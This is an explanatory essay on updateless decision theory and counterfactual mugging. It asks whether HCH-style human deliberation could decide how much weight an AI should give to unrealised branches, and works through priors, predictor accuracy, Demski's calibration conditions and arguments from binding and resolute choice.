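# Whether human deliberation can judge policies by their results in worlds that never occur

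## HCH, updateless choice and the question they raise

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. On most accounts, the agent should take in everything it has learned and then pick the best act still open to it. Under updateless decision theory, which people interested in AI began to work out in 2009, the agent instead follows the plan that looked best before certain information arrived, even when that information shows that the plan will now leave it worse off. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a model of what a person would conclude if they could consult copies of themselves, who could consult further copies in turn. Its inventor offered it as a stand-in for careful human judgment. Both ideas matter when somebody has to decide how updateless an AI should be and hopes that human deliberation can settle the question.

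The standard example of updateless choice is counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor who is very good at foreseeing what others will do tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way (the asked branch), the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way (the reward branch), the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid if asked, and gives the agent $1,000 only if so. The agent first learns of this arrangement after the toss, when the predictor asks for the money.

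| Policy | Asked branch | Reward branch | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss (ex ante), each branch has a probability of one half, so the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450. Once the agent has seen the coin and heard the request, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the $450 includes a reward in a branch that the agent now knows did not happen.

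Vladimir Nesov (2009) posed the case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. His reward was $10,000, which makes the policy worth $4,950. A reader's comment under the post points to an earlier version by Joshua Von Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent never meets the predictor again, so a reputation for paying is useless, and it had no chance to bind itself in advance. He also stipulated that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens somewhere, so with a quantum coin an agent might pay for the sake of a real counterpart who collects the money. With Nesov's coin, the agent gives up $100 for a benefit that almost no counterpart receives. Nesov asked whether paying could still be "an example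 of winning".

A case with this structure doesn't need an all-seeing predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an equivalent card game. Alice receives a card, High or Low, and may show it to her opponent. She wants to hide a high card and is tempted to show a low one. But if she is a player who shows low cards, her opponent can infer that she has a high card whenever she doesn't show it. Hiding a low card leaves her worse off now and protects her only in the deal she didn't get.

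### Policies, priors and what an agent leaves out

A policy is a rule that fixes what to do for every observation the agent might make. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent uses to evaluate policies before it takes given information into account. An updateful agent chooses the act that is best given everything it now knows. In the branch where it is asked to pay, it compares −$100 with $0 and keeps its money. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by the prior, even after learning more. In the same branch, it compares the policies' expected values, $450 and $0, and pays because the better policy prescribes it.

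McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure as a formula. The expected utility of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where the sum runs over every way *E* that things could go, U(*E*) is how much the agent values that course of events, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the agent gives it on the supposition that it implements *f*. The agent finds the *f* with the highest total before receiving any input. From then on it only has to look up the answer for whatever input arrives.

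McAllister's formula describes a later version of a proposal that the programmer Wei Dai had made two years before. *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, dates Dai's post to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and notes that the post does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". In that post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can access its own source code and a string X, which holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. Dai treats the world as a program that runs this algorithm. The AI may be unsure which of many programs its world is, so it weights each one and returns the output whose consequences across all of them it likes best.

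The AI never removes the programs that its observations contradict. Most of them make no difference to its choice anyway, because nothing in them depends on what the algorithm returns for input X. The reward branch of counterfactual mugging is an exception. The algorithm never receives the request in that branch, but the predictor's calculation depends on what the algorithm would return if it did, so the $1,000 stays in the sum.

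Updateless choice still uses evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, which is scored by a logarithmic rule. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left, so one half at the start and 4/9 after a red ball. An ordinary Bayesian, who revises probabilities as evidence comes in, would give the same answers. Martín Soto makes the same point in a comment on his essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, where he says that an updateless agent is willing to learn things but decides in advance whether a given act should depend on a given piece of information.

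Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, go further and argue that choosing by policy is the better method. An agent that selects policies can always behave like one that conditions on its observations, since "do whatever is best given what you see" is itself a policy. The reverse does not hold. They conclude that agents that select policies outperform the others where the methods differ. This is right if performance means expected value before the observation. But in the branch where the agent is asked to pay, an agent that refuses ends up $100 ahead. So the argument explains well what updateless agents gain, but it can't by itself show that expected value before the observation is the right measure of performance.

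An agent also does not have to treat all information alike. It could ignore how the coin landed and still fully consider a police report that the supposed predictor is a swindler who has never paid anyone. It could also be updateless about coins but updateful about mathematics. Such an agent would pay after an ordinary coin toss, but if the predictor had instead used the parity of some distant digit of pi, the agent would refuse once it had calculated the digit.

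An agent's degree of updatelessness depends on which kinds of information it leaves out when it evaluates policies. If the only kinds are coin flips and digits of pi, the agent can leave out neither, both, only the coin flips or only the digits. Leaving out both is more updateless than any of the alternatives, but leaving out only the coin flips is neither more nor less updateless than leaving out only the digits. Degrees of updatelessness therefore don't fall on a single scale, and saying how updateless an AI should be means listing the kinds of information it should leave out. Each further kind doubles the number of options.

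### A separate dispute: causal and evidential decision theory

This question is easily confused with an older philosophical debate between causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had performed. Their recommendations diverge when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, as when an agent's choice reveals what its exact copy is choosing in another room.

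In their usual forms both theories are updateful. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on LessWrong, points out that followers of either one refuse the mugger when they meet him, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. The formulas in MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make it plain where the disputes separate. A causal agent ranks each act *d* by

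E[U | do(D = *d*), Obs]

and an evidential agent by

E[U | D = *d*, Obs].

The "do" marks an act that the agent imagines setting from outside, so that the act has its effects but gives no evidence about its causes. "Obs" is whatever the agent has observed. Causal and evidential theory disagree about the "do", while the question of updatelessness is whether the formula should include "Obs".

MacDermott and colleagues test the separation on a case with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. Causal and evidential agents who see the million both take the $1,000 too, since the money is already there. A causal agent that does not condition on what it sees leaves the $1,000 behind, because it is choosing a policy and that policy affects the prediction. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher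 who devised HCH, also treats the choice between causal and evidential theory as a separate axis from updatelessness. Someone can therefore be quite sure about causation and still have no view on whether to pay the mugger.

### HCH

Paul Christiano (2016), in *Humans consulting HCH*, describes a person with a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what that person would say. The imitated person also has such a machine, which imitates someone who has one too, and so on. Christiano calls the whole arrangement HCH.

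The recursion is useful only if the questions get smaller as they are passed on. If everybody passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work and the definition doesn't determine an answer. A sensible person answers what they can and breaks the rest into parts. For example, they might decide that three lemmas would be enough to prove a conjecture and give one to each of three copies. Each copy proves its lemma or splits it again, then returns the result to the person who asked.

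If each person has one day and may ask ten questions, a tree ten levels deep contains about 1.1 billion person-days of thought, or roughly three million years. Each step is still the work of one person with one day and whatever knowledge and imagination they have. Each person is a bounded deliberator, a reasoner with limited time, memory and imagination.

Nobody can build HCH as defined, because perfect imitation is out of reach. Christiano describes versions that could be built, such as one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a person would answer with the help of that same algorithm's guesses. Such a system can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it. He also sees a tradeoff, since a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. The ideal version serves as a standard. He called it "our best precisely specified model"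 of a human's enlightened judgment, but also "a pretty problematic model" with few contenders. HCH is defined precisely enough that one can ask what it would conclude about updatelessness, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the answer would be correct.

### Judging a policy from inside one branch

Everyone in HCH is a copy of one human being who has lived in one world. They can reason about other worlds, and can work out the $450 in a minute, but they have no observations of how things went in a branch that didn't happen. If they review an AI's accounts in the asked branch, they find a payment of $100 and no gain to offset it. In the reward branch, they would find $1,000 coming in and no payment. The $450 appears in neither set of accounts because it comes from a calculation that gives weight to both branches. Updateful and updateless reasoners disagree about whether the unrealized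 branch deserves any weight.

This raises the question of what evidence such people could have that an AI should be updateless, and about which things. The $450 figure already depends on many assumptions, including a prior on which the coin is fair and the predictor keeps its word. A promise made before the toss would give the agent a reason to pay, but Nesov's agent never had the chance to make one.

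One response is that updateful and updateless theories don't disagree, because updateful theories are about which act is best and updateless theories are about which policy is best. *Coherent Care*, a LessWrong post that argues against this view, attributes it to Daniel Herrmann and finds something close to it in William MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory, a relative of Dai's proposal. The view may well be right about the meaning of "best", but it is little help to an agent that has just heard the request and must either hand over $100 or keep it.

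It is even less help to someone who is building the agent. A person can leave counterfactual mugging as a puzzle because they are very unlikely to face it. But a designer has to give an AI some way of choosing before anyone knows which cases it will meet, and even if the designer ignores the problem, the resulting AI will either pay or refuse. Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough, because a very capable system may run into situations that its programmers neither experienced nor imagined. Their example is a search program that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, it used the tracks of its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

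Cases involving a predictor are also less far-fetched for software than for people. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, other agents can copy or inspect an AI's source code or model weights, which gives them a far better basis for predicting it than anyone has for predicting a human stranger.

The designer's position changes what even an updateful theory recommends. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who can predict an AI that plays the stock market. He has a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI sends him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. A designer who accepts the same theory but chooses what to build before the blackmailer makes his prediction should build an AI that refuses, because then the blackmailer never releases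 the virus.

This is a point in favour of updateless design, and the designer doesn't have to care about unrealized worlds to accept it, since both outcomes are still possible when the AI is built. But it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Some coins have landed before the designer starts work, and for those the designer is in the same position as the agent in the asked branch. Other cases will depend on possibilities the designer has never thought of, and *Embedded Agency* warns that updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". The designer still has to decide which information the AI should set aside and which it should act on. Someone who doesn't trust their own first answer to that might reasonably prefer the answer they would reach through HCH, but the people inside it would still need a basis for their answer.

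## What has to be known to compare two policies, and what observation can supply

In McAllister's formula, a policy's value is the sum, over possible worlds, of probability times utility. For counterfactual mugging, this sum requires four numbers, and an agent that already knows how the coin landed needs a fifth. The breakdown below is an illustration made for this question, not a formula from the literature.

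- *p* is the probability, before the toss, of the reward branch.
- *q* is the probability that the predictor is right about what the agent would do.
- *B* is the reward.
- *c* is the payment that the predictor asks for.
- *L* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the agent still gives the reward branch after learning that it is not actual.

In the reward branch, an agent that would pay gets *B* if the predictor is right about it, which has probability *q*. An agent that would refuse gets *B* only if the predictor is wrong about it, which has probability 1 − *q*. Being a payer therefore raises the chance of the reward by *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. In the asked branch, a payer simply loses *c*. So paying is better when

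*L* · *p* · (2*q* − 1) · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *c*.

An updateful agent has *L* = 0, so the left side is zero and the agent keeps its money whatever the other numbers are. An updateless agent has *L* = 1 and makes the same comparison it would have made before the toss. Values in between describe an agent that discounts the unrealized branch without ignoring it, and they are useful mainly for showing how much weight is enough to make the agent pay. An agent can also have a different *L* for each kind of information, say 1 for coins and 0 for digits of pi, so its degree of updatelessness is then a list of these weights.

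With a fair coin, a $1,000 reward and a $100 payment, an agent with *L* = 1 does better by paying if *q* exceeds 0.55. If the predictor is never wrong, paying is better for any *L* above 0.1.

| Predictor's accuracy *q* | Paying is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 (so never) |
| 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 0.1 |

These thresholds are low. A predictor only a little better than guesswork is good enough for a fully updateless agent, and with Nesov's original reward of $10,000 the two thresholds fall to 0.505 and 0.01. The exact weight matters more when the reward is smaller. If the reward were $150, paying would be worse even with a perfect predictor unless *L* exceeded two thirds. But in the usual version it is enough to know whether *L* is close to zero.

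### What a record can show

Observation can supply *p*, since someone who has watched a thousand similar tosses land about half each way has good grounds for putting *p* near one half. The probability *p* describes what a person should expect before they know how this toss came out, so it can be near one half even though Nesov's coin is deterministic.

In the reward branch, observers can't check the predictor's forecast, because it concerns how the agent would respond to a request that nobody makes. But if the predictor writes down a forecast for everyone before tossing the coin, observers can check the forecasts for the people who land in the asked branch. Because the coin is fair, those people are a random sample of everyone. If 90 out of 100 such forecasts are right, the predictor's true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%, far above the 55% that an updateless agent needs.

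Even this record can mislead, because the term 2*q* − 1 is correct only if the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers. Otherwise one needs its accuracy for each group, and the right term is the sum of the two minus one. Suppose 90% of people pay when asked, and the predictor writes "will pay" every time. Its forecasts are right 90% of the time, but it is right about every payer and no refuser, so the term is 1 + 0 − 1, or zero. A policy of paying gains nothing, because in the reward branch refusers get the money just as payers do.

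*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) isolates the same quantity in Newcomb's problem, which is older than the transparent-box case and keeps the large box closed. The paper compares decision theories by the expected utility that would result from setting an agent's theory to each one. Which theory does better depends on how much the change of theory shifts the prediction, compared with the ratio of the small box's sum to the large one's. With $1,000 in the small box and a possible $1 million in the large one, taking only the large box does better if the change of theory raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one in a thousand. Taking both boxes does better if the theory has no effect on the prediction. If the agent is software, one could estimate this effect by altering the agent and seeing whether the prediction changes.

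A record can also show how often the predictor delivers the rewards it promises. If it delivers only one in ten, the expected reward falls to $100, and even a fully updateless agent facing a perfect predictor only breaks even. A long history of honest offers is therefore evidence in favour of paying, apart from any effect it has on people's intuitions.

None of this evidence bears on *L*. Two people, one with *L* = 0 and the other with *L* = 1, could watch the predictor make a thousand offers and agree that the coin is fair, that the predictor is almost always right and that it pays what it owes. They would make identical forecasts about the next thousand offers, and both would calculate that the policy of paying was worth $450 before the toss. But when the predictor asked each of them for $100, one would pay and the other wouldn't.

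More data won't lead the two people to agree. An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true. But *L* determines how heavily a sum of money counts in a decision, and it has no effect on how probable any observation is, so both people will assign the same probability to whatever they see next.

An experimenter could still measure the weight *L* that a particular agent uses. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, an agent facing a reward of $1,000 will pay up to *L* × $1,000, so one that stops at $300 seems to have an *L* of 0.3. The experimenter would also have to find out how much the agent values the reward, perhaps by offering it bets on coins that haven't landed yet, because only the product of *L* and *B* can be inferred from its payments. These measurements would show how the agent behaves, but not whether 0.3 is the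 right weight, which is what somebody designing an AI wants to know.

An agent can't learn the right weight from its own successes alone. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that learns in this way ends up following evidential decision theory, which is updateful in its usual form. Suppose such a learner keeps a tally of what followed each act in each situation. Under "asked for $100", paying has always led to a loss of $100 and refusing has led to no loss, so the learner comes to refuse the mugger. The rewards arrived in rounds where nobody asked for anything, so they are recorded under a different situation. If the learner instead kept a tally for each policy over whole rounds, paying would show an average gain of $450. Both tallies contain the same events, so choosing how to group them already amounts to choosing between the two weights.

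### Whether the weight is a belief or a degree of care

If *L* were a belief about the world, one could hope to find evidence for it, even if the coin and the predictor's record don't provide any. If it expresses how much an agent cares about something, the relevant evidence is about the agent. Wei Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* is a good place to start because it addresses the same question about probabilities in general.

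Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four accounts of what the weights mean. On the first, mainstream account, only one possible world is real, and a probability is a belief about which one it is. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and a probability is a belief about which of them one is in. On the third, worlds may be real to different degrees, and a probability measures how real each one is. On the fourth, all possible worlds may be real, and the weights measure how much one cares about each. Switching from belief to care does not change the form of an expected utility calculation, which still multiplies each weight by a utility.

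Dai objects that the weights look arbitrary on all four accounts. If a single world is real, for instance, nobody has any information about the process that selected it, so nobody can say what the weights should have been before the first observation. He leans towards the care account because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values, but he concedes that this may just add another hard problem about values, one that may never be solved. His worry is mainly about the starting weights (the prior), but the four accounts also have different consequences for *L*.

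*L* can't be a belief about how the coin landed. On the mainstream account, an agent that has seen the coin land knows that the reward branch isn't real, so *L* = 1 would be a mistake if it meant believing otherwise. But an updateless agent also believes that the coin landed on the asked branch. It will say so if asked, and it will take any bet on that at good odds.

It could instead be a belief that the other branch of a quantum coin toss is real, and evidence from physics would bear on that. Nesov's deterministic coin rules this out, but he didn't exclude the possibility that the predictor works by simulating the agent in detail. An agent that hears the request might then be the simulated one, inside the predictor's calculation in the reward branch, and its agreement to pay would earn a real reward for its counterpart outside.

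This possibility can make an updateful agent pay. Suppose the predictor is always right, running a full simulation in a share *s* of its calculations and relying on statistics for the rest. Suppose also that the agent cares about the counterpart's money and gives equal weight to being a simulated agent and being a real one in the same situation. For every 100 real requests there are 100*s* simulated ones, so paying produces a net gain if 100*s* × $1,000 is more than 100 × $100. This requires *s* to exceed 0.1, the same threshold as for *L* in the table above. The weight on the reward branch here comes from the agent's belief about whether it is in a simulation, and observers could gather evidence about that by finding out how the predictor works. If the predictor never simulates anyone, the agent no longer has this reason to pay, however accurate the predictor is.

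Without quantum branches and simulations, care seems the more natural interpretation. An agent can know that it is in the branch where it is asked and still care about how things would have gone in the other one. Dai notes that this interpretation fits well with the idea that ordinary updating approximates updateless choice and works in most situations, but not in counterfactual mugging.

A reader objects in the comments under Dai's post that this makes reasoning a matter of taste: if anyone may weight worlds as they please, why not care only about worlds where everything turns out well? One reply is that people don't care in this way, and would hardly put all their money into lottery tickets even if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. Another suggestion in the exchange is that wishful thinking comes from working out the consequences of one's own weights badly,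 not from having different weights.

If that is right, people can make mistakes about *L* even if it is a matter of care. They can overlook what a weight commits them to, or report one weight and act on another. Evidence about *L* would then be what they choose, what they say they care about and whether they still endorse it after working through its consequences. But two people could avoid all these mistakes and still have different weights. Not everyone fully accepts the care reading, either. *what does probability really mean*, a later question on LessWrong, reports that many people seem to prefer it but expresses reservations.

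### Why asking which theory wins doesn't settle the weight

Many people who argue about decision theory hope to avoid such questions by looking at results. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* suggests that this hope is why anyone thinks there is a true decision theory. Nobody asks whether Turing machines or register machines are the true model of computation, but with decision theories one can go through the cases, see "who gets what", and feel that one theory is obviously better. The post questions that feeling. Counterfactual mugging illustrates why, because who gets what depends on which outcomes one counts.

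In a separate article, Oesterheld argues that no measure of performance is neutral, because the choice of measure determines which theories score well. The table shows this for the mugger's offer with a perfect predictor.

| What one counts | Agents that pay | Agents that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both branches of one toss | +$450 | $0 |
| The asked branch alone, after the toss | −$100 | $0 |
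| 1,000 offers with separate tosses, half landing each way | +$450,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 offers that all depend on one toss, which landed on the asked branch | −$100,000 | $0 |

Payers do better on the average over both branches, and refusers do better on the payoff in the actual branch. Someone who uses the average has decided that the reward branch still matters after the toss (*L* = 1). Someone who counts only the actual branch has set *L* to 0, so neither can use their score to persuade the other.

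The offers with separate tosses don't solve the problem, because a person with *L* = 0 has no reason to dispute that payers end up with $450,000 of real money in the actual world. If they had to fix one policy for all thousand offers in advance, they would choose to pay. They would still say that any single payment, considered after its toss, gains nothing unless it affects later offers. When all the offers depend on the same toss, payers in the asked branch lose $100 a thousand times and receive nothing. The average that justifies their policy includes $1 million in the other branch, which nobody in the asked branch will see.

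Advocates of updateless theories have noticed the lack of a common measure. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues informally from well-known decision problems and admits that a general-purpose metric would be preferable. There is also reason to doubt that any theory could win everywhere. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a recipe for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which its followers do worse than somebody else, whichever option the theory recommends. One can reply that such problems are unfair, but the paper points out that one way of resisting the argument would also change how people compare theories in familiar cases, including Newcomb's problem. A theory's wins therefore have to be weighed against its losses, which requires a view about which problems count and how much.

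### Demski's conditions for a fair test

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* offers a more careful way to evaluate decision procedures. Demski distinguishes a decision-point, which consists of an agent's beliefs and available acts, from a decision problem, which is a process that runs a decision procedure and produces a course of events. In counterfactual mugging, the process includes a coin toss. On one outcome it presents the procedure with a request for money, and on the other it checks how the procedure would respond to that request. The process may run the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't read the procedure's source code. On this view, a good procedure achieves high expected utility across a broad range of problems.

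Running the procedure can show that a problem's written description is false of the agents who follow that procedure. In the Smoking Lesion, a standard case, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Philosophers generally agree that causal decision theory recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it. But if every follower of the theory smokes, smoking isn't a sign of the lesion among them, so the statistics in the story are false of the agents it is supposed to test. Demski thinks it unfair to give an agent a false description of its situation and then blame it for choosing badly. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when the agent runs that procedure.

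The philosopher David Lewis disagreed, holding that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski replies that this makes sense for someone giving advice, but that a designer has no reason to build such a flaw into an agent. Demski also accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and regards calibration as a simplification that a proper theory of learning should eventually replace.

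Calibration can mean two things, and the difference matters for the mugger's offer. Under *observation calibration*, the process supplies an observation each time it consults the procedure, and the agent's beliefs must equal the true probabilities given the event observed. An agent told that the coin landed on the branch where it is asked to pay should be certain that it did, because the probability of an outcome given that same outcome is 1. When the coin has landed the other way, the predictor may give the procedure the same observation hypothetically. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition whether the agent pays or refuses, and one can compare the average payoffs, which are $450 for paying and $0 for refusing.

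*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter. It requires beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions on which the process puts an agent in a given state of belief, including those inside the predictor's calculation. If the predictor consults the procedure once in the reward branch, an agent is certain after every toss that the coin landed on the asked branch, and is wrong half the time. To fix this, one must tell the agent only that it seems to be facing a request and might be part of a prediction. The agent then has the same reason to pay as one worried about being simulated, and can act on that reason without being updateless. The exact probabilities depend on how one counts several occurrences of the same state, which Demski regards as a disadvantage of the stricter condition.

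Demski's case for updateless choice has two explicit conditions: that one prefers observation calibration because it covers more problems, and that one agrees to judge procedures by their average performance. Under these conditions, it is better to pay, and updateless decision theory is optimal. His test improves on informal comparisons of who gets what because it removes cases in which the agent being tested could never find itself. It also answers the suggestion that payers do well only because somebody has misdescribed the case.

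But the second condition assumes what the refuser denies, because an average over many runs gives full weight to those where the coin landed the other way, which again sets *L* = 1. A refuser can accept everything Demski says about calibration, agree that payers average $450, and still ask why an agent that knows its coin landed on the asked branch should be judged by that average. The first condition isn't neutral either. Demski says that observation calibration favours updateless theories and the stricter condition favours updateful ones, and that both seem to capture something meaningful and may even turn out to be equally general.

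Another drawback he identifies is that a decision problem, in his sense, doesn't supply a prior, so an updateless procedure has to include its own. Causal and evidential theories need only the beliefs the agent has when it chooses. The test can therefore show which policy is best in a problem whose probabilities somebody has specified, but it can't show that an agent's own prior matches them.

Demski also argues from the purpose that an agent's many decisions share, and his argument allows for an agent that refuses to pay. Such an agent may "prefer avoiding Counterfactual Mugging, because it wants its utility in the real world". For this agent, how the coin lands is partly a question about what to care about, and learning the answer can properly change what it does. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out. If he is right, though, an agent that refuses may be neither misinformed nor confused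 about the odds, and further runs of the problem would give it no reason to pay.

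## Arguments from commitment and consistency

Someone who counts only the actual branch won't be persuaded by an average over both branches. But they already accept that paying is the better policy before the coin lands, so an advocate of paying can start there. The argument has four steps.

1. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
2. An agent that could bind itself before the toss would therefore bind itself to pay.
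3. A good decision theory shouldn't leave its followers in need of binding. It should tell them, at every point, to do what they would have bound themselves to do.
4. So the agent should pay when asked, even if it never bound itself.

Every person inside HCH could follow this argument without observing the other branch. Updateful theorists accept the first two steps. An updateful agent that expects the toss would give up to $450 for a device that forced it to pay. They reject the third step because they think an agent can have an excellent reason to commit to paying now and, if it is still free to choose later, an excellent reason to refuse.

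The second step also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Nesov's agent hears of the arrangement only after the toss, so it never wanted beforehand to be someone who pays. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the agent would have bound itself if it had thought of the case before the toss. Honouring such a hypothetical wish is harder to defend than honouring an actual one.

### Planning around a later refusal

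Philosophers who study sequences of choices distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. Adding a stage to the mugger's offer shows the difference. Before the toss, the agent learns the whole setup and can buy, for $50, a device that will force it to pay if asked. The predictor is never wrong.

A naive agent plans to pay and sees no need for the device. It changes its mind when asked to pay, and because the predictor foresaw this, it gets nothing in the reward branch. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last choice. It expects to refuse if left free, so going without the device is worth $0 and buying it is worth $450 − $50 = $400. It therefore buys the device. A resolute agent, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, plans to pay and then pays because it planned to.

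| Agent | Asked branch | Reward branch | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated, buys the device | −$150 | +$950 | +$400 |
| Resolute or updateless | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |

A sophisticated agent that follows an updateful theory never adopts a plan that it will later abandon, so it is dynamically consistent in the sense philosophers usually mean. The accusation of inconsistency over time, often made against updateful theories, therefore fails against this agent. Wei Dai has pointed to a different defect. Before the agent learns how the coin landed, it would rewrite itself, if it could, into an agent that pays.

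The sophisticated agent ends up $50 behind the updateless one however the coin lands, so even someone who gives the unrealized branch no weight can see this defect. But this argument doesn't apply to Nesov's original case, where nobody sells a device and there is no earlier stage. There, an agent that refuses to pay when asked keeps its $100.

Resolute choice doesn't clearly carry over either. Meacham (2010) notes in *Binding and Its Consequences* that McClennen's proposal, like similar ones by Michael Bratman and David Gauthier, depends on a plan or commitment the agent made earlier. An agent that resolved before the toss to pay can be resolute when asked, but Nesov's agent made no such resolution. Somebody could therefore hold that people should stick to their actual plans and still deny that the agent should pay in the original case.

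### Whether the need to be bound is a fault

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne rejected the third step in 2004, using a case they call Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her (½, ¼ and so on), but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so under standard decision theory she should take it. She takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

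If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her theory is sound and that she merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a theory has a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defense of causal decision theory. In a well-known problem, a man must choose between going to Damascus and going to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, is waiting in the city he expects the man to choose. Some defenders of the theory respond by letting the man pick a city with a randomizing device that Death can't predict. This would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half, but it would also change the problem he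 faces. Meacham thinks the Binding Principle has the same flaw. Saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only shows that she would be fine in a different situation, and the theory still leads her to disaster in this one.

A theory would have an excuse if no rule could do better without binding. Meacham shows that some rules can. His own example, cohesive decision theory, ranks each complete strategy *S* by

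CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) · *iu*(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, *ic* gives the agent's initial probability for *w* on the supposition that it follows *S*, and *iu* is the agent's initial utility for *w*. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. This has the same form as McAllister's formula for updateless choice, and it too lets the agent act on what it has learned.

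Meacham's criticism of the Binding Principle is convincing, but it is a weaker argument for paying the mugger than for changing Eve's theory. Eve ends up nine units worse off in the only world her story contains, and one can see that without any view about unrealized branches. An agent that refuses the mugger does better than a payer if the coin lands one way and worse if it lands the other, so its loss isn't certain. One could therefore revise standard theory to spare Eve her loss and still refuse the mugger. Meacham claims only that such cases count against standard theory, some form of which may still be best on balance. His alternative also has awkward results. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys, even if she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

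### What an agent controls when it chooses

Updateful theorists can also explain why a good plan might include an act that is not good when the time comes to perform it. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses an example from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a second box is visibly empty. After taking one box or both, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

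| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Each plan that ends with a bet on "right" does worse than some other plan, whatever the predictor foresaw. The first row does worse than the fourth, and the third does worse than the second. Yet at the betting stage, a causal agent bets on "right" because it is almost certain that the predictor was right. The agent has learned nothing new about the world since the first stage, and its goals haven't changed.

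Schwarz accepts this mismatch. He argues that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of somebody else. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent who hears the mugger's request can decide what happens to its $100, but it can't go back and choose a plan for both branches.

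This is a coherent reason to reject the third step, but it is unlikely to persuade an updateless theorist, who doubts that one's own later choices are much like a stranger's. It is also less useful to a designer than to an agent. Schwarz says that evaluating whole plans is appropriate when somebody controls all the choices at once. A designer who writes an AI's program before the toss has that control, so by Schwarz's standard the designer should compare plans.

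### Which act is right and which agent to build

Paul Christiano thinks the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic, because academic philosophers are asking which act to call "right", while people who work on AI are asking how a machine should make decisions. He sees little real disagreement about the machine. He says causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building an AI that uses causal decision theory, because building one would have bad consequences, and that designers should lean towards updatelessness. He also expects most causal decision theorists to agree that they would do well to stop taking the acts they call right, if they could.

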